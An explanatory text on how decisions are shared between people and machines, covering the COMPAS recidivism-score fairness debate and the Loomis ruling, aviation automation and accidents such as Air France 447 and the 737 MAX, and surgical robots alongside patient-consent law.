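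A COMPAS score ranks a person against a comparison group, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The same label can correspond to different probabilities of reoffending in different groups. In Broward County, Florida, 61.2 per cent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women with the same rating, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the investigative news organisation ProPublica. A judge who detains people whose chance of reoffending is above 50 per cent would have reason to detain the average high-risk man and release the average high-risk woman, but could not learn this from the label alone.

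According to the company's guide, the general score is meant to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Researchers mostly check it against arrests or convictions. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some arrested people have done nothing wrong. Arrest rates also depend on where the police patrol. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as whether a defendant came to court.

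ProPublica found that COMPAS correctly ranked pairs of defendants by risk 63.6 per cent of the time. In its own study, Northpointe had reported 68 per cent and described values of 70 per cent or more as satisfactory.

### ProPublica's findings and the company's reply

ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for later arrests. For its main comparison, it used 7,214 people it could follow for two years and counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

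| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the program made different kinds of mistakes for the two groups, even though it was right about as often for both.

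Northpointe's researchers disputed the analysis in a technical reply published in July 2016. They argued that a judge who sees a score doesn't know who will reoffend, so she needs the score to mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race. By that measure, called predictive parity, COMPAS did fairly well, since 63 and 59 per cent are close. The company attributed the different error rates to the two groups' different rates of reoffending.

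Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year datasets. This inflated the rates of reoffending and therefore the positive predictive values in the last row of the table. The error barely changed the gap in false alarms, because it involved only reoffenders.

### Why both fairness measures cannot hold

The conflict arises for the same reason that a positive medical test is less reliable when the disease is rarer. Suppose a program assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people would reoffend, and in group B, 200 would. In both groups, the program flags 70 per cent of the people who would reoffend and 30 per cent of those who would not, so its error rates are the same for both.

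In group A, the tool flags 350 people who would reoffend and 150 who would not, so 70 per cent of its flags are right. In group B, it flags 140 who would reoffend and 240 who would not, so only 37 per cent are right. A judge who gave a flag the same weight in both groups would seriously overestimate the risk that flagged people in group B would reoffend.

Now suppose the developer adjusts the program so that 70 per cent of alarms are right in both groups, while it still catches 70 per cent of reoffenders in each. In group B, it can then flag only 60 of the 800 people who would not reoffend. That is a false-positive rate of 7.5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in group A, so people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to group A.

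The general relation is

f = r / (1 − r) × (1 − v) / v × s,

where f is the false-positive rate, r the share of the group who reoffend, v the positive predictive value and s the sensitivity. If v and s are the same in two groups and r differs, f has to differ too, unless the program makes no false alarms at all. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017 in response to the COMPAS dispute.

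Northpointe and ProPublica were therefore answering different questions. Northpointe's measure helps a judge decide how far to trust a score. ProPublica's is closer to the complaint of a defendant who would not have reoffended, which is that people like him were wrongly labelled so often. A court could equalise the false-positive rates by setting a different cut-off for each race, but it would then treat two people with the same forecast differently because of their race.

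In its reply, the company also assumes that arrests measure crime equally well in both groups. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the gap between 51 and 39 per cent exaggerates the difference in behaviour. An alarm could then predict arrest equally well for both groups but predict crime less well for black defendants. We cannot tell from ProPublica's data how much this happened, because they include only crimes that led to an arrest.

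### State v. Loomis

In the same year, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a judge could use COMPAS in sentencing. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

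Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process because he could not check its accuracy while Northpointe kept the calculation secret, because it was based on groups and not on him, and because it took his gender into account. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected all three arguments but limited how the score could be used.

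On secrecy, Bradley replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, such as the number of his earlier arrests, and he could have corrected them or argued that the scores were wrong. This answer is weak because Loomis could confirm that he had been arrested 12 times but could not dispute how much weight the program gave those arrests. A defence expert had testified that the court did not know which state's population the program compared him with.

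On gender, the court accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates and that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. The Broward figures support that point. The court also found no proof that the trial judge had relied on gender. Loomis had not raised an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether the program would survive one.

Under the ruling, a Wisconsin judge may consider the score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective, and what conditions to attach to that supervision. She may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determining factor in whether community supervision is safe. She must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

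The report she receives must carry written warnings, including that the calculation is secret, that some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The last warning matters because results vary from place to place. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same department found the general scale reliable but the violence scale below the usual standard.

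Bradley had a good reason for limiting the score. Sentences also serve to punish and deter, and a forecast of reoffending doesn't help decide what punishment a person deserves. It can even conflict with that judgment. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to receive a medium or high score, after adjusting for their records and other factors, yet many judges treat youth as a reason for a milder sentence.

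The line between permitted and forbidden uses is hard to draw, though. If the only alternative to community supervision is prison, a judge who uses the score to decide whether supervision is safe is also using it to help decide whether to send the offender to prison. She can satisfy the rule by citing other factors, such as a criminal record, which most defendants with high scores have. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Nobody can check such a statement in a single case, but an experiment with randomly assigned scores, like the one described for officials, could show how much scores usually affect sentences.

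The warning that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, applies to every forecast. A judge who feels sure that a particular man will reoffend is also generalizing from people she has seen before, and her sample is smaller and less systematic than the data behind the score. The warning means she should not treat a score as a fact about the man, but it is no reason to trust her instinct more than the score.

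### The broken leg

The Wisconsin court expects judges to disregard scores that do not fit the other facts about a defendant. It quotes the state's corrections department, which predicts that its staff will disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases because of circumstances the tools do not capture.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, profession and habits gives him a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs, which are too rare to show up in the data. A court would face a similar case if a formula predicted that a man with a long record of burglary would reoffend, but he was now dying in a hospice.

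A broken leg is unusually good evidence because nobody doubts that it happened, it almost certainly keeps the professor at home, and the formula has not already taken it into account. Judges rarely have reasons this good for departing from a score. A defendant may look sorry, or have a supportive mother in the public gallery, and the judge has to guess how informative this is, if at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that a program cannot see from noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness, but a judge can mistake noise for insight.

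Overriding a formula also creates an error when the formula was right. Suppose a formula correctly predicts in 70 of 100 cases whether a person will reoffend, and a judge reverses ten of its predictions. If she picks the ten at random, she will on average correct three mistakes and create seven, leaving 66 correct predictions. To improve on the formula, she has to find cases in which it is wrong more than half the time. Meehl and two colleagues wrote in 1989 that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many of them.

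Exceptions to the formula may therefore be worth allowing if the person making them must name a specific fact, explain why the formula doesn't account for it, and record the result. If people keep citing the same fact, a developer can add it to the formula.

Experiments comparing formulas with people give this caution some support. An earlier study found that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical programs did. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found the same under similar conditions, but the programs did better on three other datasets. Their advantage was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such quick feedback. The programs also did better when everyone received more detailed information, although human judgement might have been expected to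 help there. But the participants were not judges, and none met a defendant.

### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared a program with judges, using records of bail decisions in New York City. They chose bail because the law allows these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will flee or be arrested again. At sentencing, a judge may knowingly imprison a low-risk offender because he deserves it, and it would be wrong to count that as a bad forecast. The researchers mainly tried to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court.

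Their program used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The program was routine to train but difficult to test, because nobody knew what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers could not assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judges might have jailed them for good reasons that the files did not mention.

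To solve this, the researchers relied on the fact that the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. The program can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, which leaves 80, the same number the strict judge released. Since all 90 were actually released, the records show what the remaining 80 did, and the researchers can compare their offences with those of the strict judge's 80 without guessing what anyone would have done.

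This comparison can only test jailing more of the defendants a lenient judge released. To estimate what would happen if the program released people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume how risky those people were. They ran the simulation under several assumptions, including that these defendants were riskier than their files suggested.

In the simulations, the program could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without any increase in crime. A city could not have both gains in full. The program could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

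The judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants. Above a certain level of predicted risk, their release rate barely changed as risk rose. They often released high-risk people facing minor charges, and treated low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest defendants.

The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. Releasing people according to this model's predictions led to less crime than the judges' own decisions. The model copied the judges' general approach but not their variations from case to case, so those variations seem to have done more harm than good on average, though some may still have been justified by unusual facts that the model lacked.

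The study is strong evidence that a program can forecast missed court dates better than many judges in one city. It is weaker evidence about the tools courts use, because the researchers built their own program, and COMPAS and its rivals mostly use simpler methods. The gains also come from a simulation in which the program's recommendations are always followed, whereas real judges often override risk scores. A city that adopted the program would first have to decide whether it wanted less crime, fewer people in jail or some of each.

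## Aviation: what the autopilot decides and what the pilot decides

The autopilot is the most familiar machine that carries out actions rather than only making forecasts. The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an early one near Paris in 1914 by flying past spectators with both hands in the air. Airline crews today usually switch the autopilot on within minutes of take-off and leave it on for most of the flight.

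### How an autopilot holds an altitude

The crew enter a route into the flight computer and set an altitude and a speed. To hold the altitude, the autopilot runs a feedback loop. It measures the current altitude, subtracts it from the target and commands a climb or descent in proportion to the difference:

climb rate = k × (target altitude − measured altitude)

If k is 5 per minute and the aircraft is 100 feet too low, the autopilot commands a climb of 500 feet per minute. At 20 feet too low, it commands only 100 feet per minute, so the aircraft settles at the target instead of overshooting. The gap is about 37 feet after 12 seconds and less than one foot after a minute. A second loop moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, until the actual climb rate matches the commanded one. A similar loop adjusts engine power to hold the speed. Real autopilots also correct for errors that persist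 and for how fast the error is changing.

An autopilot's control loop does not distinguish a sensible target from a disastrous one. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus was descending towards Strasbourg. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the control panel was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as steep. The autopilot accurately held that steeper descent until the aircraft hit a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

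### An automatic landing in fog

In June 1965 a British Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. Airlines now use automatic landing mainly in fog, when pilots cannot see well enough to land by hand. If pilots can see 100 metres along the runway and are landing at 140 knots (72 metres a second), a light comes into view about a second and a half before they reach it.

Before the approach, the captain checks that the reported visibility is above the legal minimum for her aircraft, her crew and the runway, and that she has enough fuel to go elsewhere. She then decides whether to attempt the landing, wait or divert. She may decline any landing, but she may attempt one that the rules prohibit only in an emergency.

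If she goes ahead, the autopilot follows two radio beams from the ground. One marks the centreline of the runway and the other marks the descent path, usually a 3-degree slope. The feedback loop works as before, except that the error is now the aircraft's distance from each beam. Several autopilot channels run together and compare their results, and on the most capable aircraft the remaining channels can complete the landing if one fails close to the ground. At about 50 feet the system raises the nose to slow the descent. It then reduces engine power and lines the aircraft up with the runway. After touchdown it steers along the centreline while the automatic brakes slow the aircraft.

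On some approaches the captain must see certain runway lights by a set height, such as 50 feet, or abandon the landing. Other approaches have no such height, and she may see nothing until the wheels are on the ground. She can still abandon the landing until touchdown, for example if a warning appears or another aircraft has strayed onto the runway. She does this by pressing a switch, and the autopilot usually flies the climb as well.

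The captain therefore makes the final decision, but with no view outside she depends on the instruments, so much of the effective authority lies with the machine. The same is true when a family doctor receives a machine's result from a retinal photograph that she cannot read herself. Testing makes this dependence reasonable. European certification rules, for example, require the manufacturer to show that the system would touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway no more than about once in a million landings. Engineers can measure the touchdown point to within a few metres, and the results of few other tasks can be checked so precisely.

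### The captain's legal authority

Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. She may also depart from the rules of the air when safety makes this absolutely necessary. In the United States, section 91.3 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes her "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break other flight rules as far as the emergency demands. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask her for a written report afterwards.

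These provisions mainly settle disputes between people. If a controller directs a flight towards a thunderstorm, or the airline wants the crew to continue with a sick passenger on board, the captain's decision prevails. Neither text requires manufacturers to build aircraft that carry out every control input the captain makes. Engineers have limited what the controls can do in a few situations, and in one, regulators require pilots to follow a machine's instructions.

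### Where the machine has the last word

The angle at which a wing meets the air is called the angle of attack. If it is too steep, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. On Airbus airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers that move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers keep the angle of attack, bank and speed within set limits, so a pilot cannot exceed the steepest safe angle of attack even by pulling the stick all the way back. On Boeing's 777, the controls grow heavier near the limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

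Chesley Sullenberger landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds had disabled both engines. The plane's stall protection let him pull the stick fully back in the last seconds without stalling, though American investigators found that the software had held the nose somewhat lower than he commanded. All 155 people survived. Three months earlier, the same kind of protection had failed on a Qantas A330 off Western Australia. One of its three air-data units sent false readings, and the computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt.

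In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with a more drastic system, automatic ground-collision avoidance, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When only a last-moment manoeuvre would still avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, though a conscious pilot can override it. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a dive while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Its designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid collisions. They delayed the pull-up as long as possible because pilots would have switched the system off if it had intervened needlessly.

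Some light aircraft can land themselves if the pilot collapses. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, starts when a passenger presses a button or when the system detects that the pilot has stopped responding. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. It then announces the planned landing by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

Garmin reported the first use of Autoland in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when the cabin lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the low pressure triggered Autoland, which announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated. But according to the operator, both pilots were alert and could have taken over. They chose to leave the system on and monitor it because of the ice, cloud and mountains around them,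 and it landed the plane safely near Denver.

### The Überlingen collision

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how many seconds remain before the two come closest. If a collision threatens, typically within 15 to 35 seconds, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other an order to descend. On most aircraft the pilots still fly the manoeuvre by hand.

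On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children, and a cargo Boeing with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his equipment. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on board both aircraft, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people.

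The German investigators faulted the controller and his employer's staffing, but also found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important safeguard against collisions. In 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller has said the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

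Even good human judgement can do harm in this situation, because the two orders protect the aircraft only if both crews follow them. The crews have no time to ask each other what they intend, so a captain who departs from her order, even for a sensible reason, makes her aircraft unpredictable to the other captain. By the definition used here, each captain still makes the final decision because her hands are on the controls, but the rule leaves her almost no discretion.

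### What the exceptions have in common

In most of these cases a person has only seconds to act, and may be unconscious or have wrong information. Everyone on board wants to avoid hitting the ground or another aircraft, whereas the two sides in a lawsuit want opposite outcomes. Engineers can measure success in feet and seconds, so they can test the machine thousands of times before anyone's life depends on it.

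Emergency landing systems fit this pattern less well. Autoland may fly for 20 minutes, long enough to deliberate, and its choice of airport is the kind captains normally make. It is justified because nobody else on board can land the aircraft. When a competent pilot is present, as in Colorado, that justification no longer applies, and the pilot can switch the system off.

The harm from a false alarm also matters. A needless pull-up usually gives a fighter pilot a few unpleasant seconds, but missing a necessary one kills him, so the threshold rule for acting on a forecast favours intervening even when a crash is far from certain. The threshold is much higher if the intervention can itself bring the aircraft down.

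### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Because the readings no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without stall protection. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew could have kept it that way by holding a known nose angle and engine power. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute.

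Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the stick back. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he could not work out what was happening. Four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

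The stall warning made things harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again.

The French investigators reported in 2012 that the co-pilots of Air France 447 had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The autopilot had flown the routine part of the flight and disconnected when the speed readings became unreliable. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described how operators lose practice when automation takes over routine work, and then have to deal with the cases the machine cannot handle. The crew had the final decision, but for most of the four minutes before the crash they did not know that the aircraft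 had stalled.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. They were mounted further forward and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

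On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it again with a switch on his control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after he released the switch. This happened more than 20 times. He then handed over to his first officer, whose corrections were weaker, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. With an off-duty pilot helping them, they had switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely.

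After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots about this remedy. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew tried it when a sensor failed shortly after take-off. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that should have raised the nose. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds. American investigators found that Boeing's tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a broken sensor sets off, which the pilots faced on both flights. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and its input is limited so that pilots can counter it by pulling back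 on the control column.

The pilots had formal authority over these aircraft throughout, and the override switches were within reach. The Lion Air crew had the means to intervene but lacked the information, and the conditions for human oversight that the EDPS adopted include both. The system also appeared to meet the conditions that justify the exceptions, since time was short, everyone shared the goal and the angle of attack was measurable. But the system took that measurement from a single sensor without checking it against another source.

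Stall protection that kept working might have saved Air France 447, whereas the MAX crews needed the automation to stop. A rule that the human should always prevail, or that the machine should, would have failed in one of these cases. Who prevails matters less than how well the system handles bad data and whether the crew know what it is doing when it takes control or hands it over.

### Flying with fewer pilots

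Early long-haul airliners carried a navigator and a flight engineer, but better instruments later replaced both. European rules require two pilots on every passenger jet. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would let airlines put fewer pilots on long flights. A later step would be to fly with one pilot from take-off to landing.

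In 2025 EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, rejected for now the case for having one pilot in the cruise, concluding that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this was as safe as having two with current cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) called the result expected, since the agency had said in January that cockpits would have to change first.

The detailed evidence comes from *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written by contractors at the Dutch and German aerospace centres. It draws on a survey, interviews and experiments in two flight simulators. In the experiments, one pilot flew while the other was away from the cockpit for up to 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

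Researchers found no substitute for cross-checking, in which each pilot looks for the other's mistakes. In one simulated emergency, a pilot working alone selected the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error went uncorrected until his colleague came back and they worked through the decision together. With current technology, software could check some predictable tasks but not every decision.

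A second pilot also notices when the first is ill. In an earlier simulator study, noticing took 90 seconds on average. A colleague can spot sweating, closing eyes or illogical actions, and can ask questions. Cameras and heart monitors are less accurate, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired. Software that looks for strange commands would be of little use during cruise, because even a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time.

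The sleeping pilot isn't a ready backup either. Research reviewed by Rutten and colleagues shows that people can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. Their own experiment found no effect on how crews performed, but it had few participants. In the simulator, the waking pilot had to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes, and most pilots found this rule hard to follow in an emergency, particularly when the captain was the one waking. The lone pilot also could not leave her seat, and healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks.

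The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of their planned cockpit systems, so the study could not assess how well those systems would work. Its failure to show equal safety therefore does not prove greater danger. EASA wants manufacturers to develop new cockpit technology and collect data on it with two pilots on board before it reconsiders. That work has slowed, and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the rulemaking on "smart cockpits" as on hold at the end of October 2025.

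AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reports that on 29 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation jets designed for two. The agency cited widespread violations by training providers and an accident rate about twice that of comparable Citations approved for a single pilot. Industry groups dispute the figures, which count accidents per aircraft rather than per hour flown. The comparison is also weak evidence on whether two pilots are safer than one, because both groups of jets could fly with one. The difference may have more to do with cockpit design or training.

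In cruise, the autopilot already does most of the physical flying, so this is the easiest part of the second pilot's job to replace. The difficulty for EASA is the rest of the job, which is to diagnose problems, including problems with the other pilot, and to question that pilot's decisions.

### Recommendations and continuous support

AI could help with those decisions without making them. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested two approaches with 32 airline pilots who had to choose where to divert. Many airlines teach pilots to list the facts, the options and the risks before they decide. A program that only recommends an airport skips these steps, so the pilot has to reason backwards from the recommendation to check whether it makes sense.

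The researchers built four versions of a tablet program that showed nearby airports and their weather, runways and facilities. One recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another, which they call continuous support, highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight but did not recommend any airport. A third combined the two, and the fourth showed only the information. Eight pilots used each version in a flight simulator. The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, so the experiment tested ways of presenting advice, not the abilities of recent AI.

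In one scenario, Hamburg airport had closed after a power cut. The program favoured nearby Hanover, but it had no air traffic data, so it could not account for the many other flights that would also be heading there. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic.

| Version of the program | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 |
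| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the group given recommendations alone did significantly worse than the group given plain information. The numbers are too small to establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations. Highlights could also mislead. The program marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

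In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the program favoured Casablanca, the nearest airport. Four pilots the researchers consulted beforehand said they would rather land in Europe, but 31 of the 32 participants chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had only the plain information. Agreement with a machine is therefore poor evidence that the machine influenced the decision, as with the official who signed 199 of 200 letters. The pilots who had both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, apparently because many had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency. With so few pilots, this difference could be due to chance.

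When asked what helped most, 30 of the 32 pilots named the quick overview of information they normally have to gather from several places. They were divided on the recommendations. Some suggested that the program hold back its recommendation until they had made their own choice. One compared this to good practice between colleagues, where a captain keeps his opinion to himself at first so that the first officer doesn't simply agree with him.

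Such products are now appearing. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty. The system was one of ten finalists in an EASA competition in September 2026. Kairós promises that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which describes formal authority. An experiment like the one with Hanover would show how often pilots notice what the software leaves out.

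EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. In June 2026 it extended its technical guidance to more advanced automation, including operations with a remote human user or none.

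## Surgery and treatment: what machines carry out and what doctor and patient decide

Decisions about surgery involve a patient as well as a professional and a machine. Unlike an airline passenger, who has no say in whether the captain attempts a landing in fog, a surgical patient can refuse the operation even if every doctor recommends it. A knee replacement shows the part that patient, surgeon and machine each play.

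### A knee replacement from start to finish

Suppose a 68-year-old woman has severe arthritis in one knee. Her surgeon examines her and her X-rays and judges that an artificial joint would probably relieve the pain. He decides whether to offer the operation, but she decides whether to have it. She may prefer painkillers and a walking stick because she is nursing her husband and cannot spend weeks recovering.

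If the patient agrees to a knee replacement, the hospital takes a CT scan. Some hospitals use TSolution One, a bone-cutting robot whose planning software designs a procedure around the patient's anatomy. The surgeon checks the size, position and angle of the implant, makes any changes and approves the plan. In the operating theatre, the surgeon opens the knee and helps the robot match the real bone to the scan. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor.

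The surgeon approves every cut in the plan before the robot starts milling. After that he has only a veto, because the robot keeps cutting unless he stops it. He needs the veto only if the robot departs from the plan or the plan turns out to be wrong, and he can stop the robot at any point and finish with ordinary saws.

The surgeon may find something unexpected, such as an infection, while the patient is under a general anaesthetic. English law then lets him do what she agreed to and whatever cannot safely wait until she wakes up. The robot does the most precise part of the work, but it doesn't decide whether to operate, which plan to follow or when to give up.

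### Montgomery and the patient's last word

British courts long let doctors judge how much a patient needed to know before she agreed to treatment. The UK Supreme Court ended that in 2015 in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and she faced a risk of 9 to 10 per cent that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician did not tell her. The obstetrician considered the risk of serious harm to the baby very small, and believed that most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interest. The shoulders did get stuck. The boy went short of oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to deliver him, and he has cerebral palsy.

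The Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk in the treatment she recommends, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The duty has narrow exceptions, for example when the patient is unconscious and treatment cannot wait.

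The obstetrician may have been right that serious harm was unlikely. But only the mother could say how she weighed a caesarean against a small chance of having a severely disabled child, and she would still have had to weigh them if the forecast had been more accurate.

The doctor decides which treatments to offer, and the patient makes the final decision on whether to be treated. A competent adult can refuse treatment even if she will die without it. In 2002 an English court upheld the right of a paralysed woman, known as Ms B, to have her ventilator switched off against her doctors' wishes. Patients have no matching right to demand treatment. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors need to discuss only the alternatives they consider reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports their view.

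None of these cases was about a machine's advice, but the same rules would apply to it. If a robot adds a risk that a reasonable patient would care about, the surgeon has to mention it. If software that ranks treatments leaves out radiotherapy when it should be listed, and the doctor doesn't notice, the patient still makes the final decision, but from an incomplete list.

### The scale of surgical autonomy

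The phrase "robotic surgery" covers machines that do very different amounts of the work. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed sorting them into six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Controls every movement | The da Vinci system |
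| 1 | Guides or limits the movement of a tool | Keeps continuous control | Spine robots that position a drill guide |
| 2 | Carries out a task that a person has started | Sets the task, watches and intervenes if necessary | A waterjet that removes prostate tissue |
| 3 | Proposes a plan and carries it out after approval | Chooses or approves the plan | The bone-cutting robot |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions | Supervises | No robot cleared in the US by the end of 2023 |
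| 5 | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | None |

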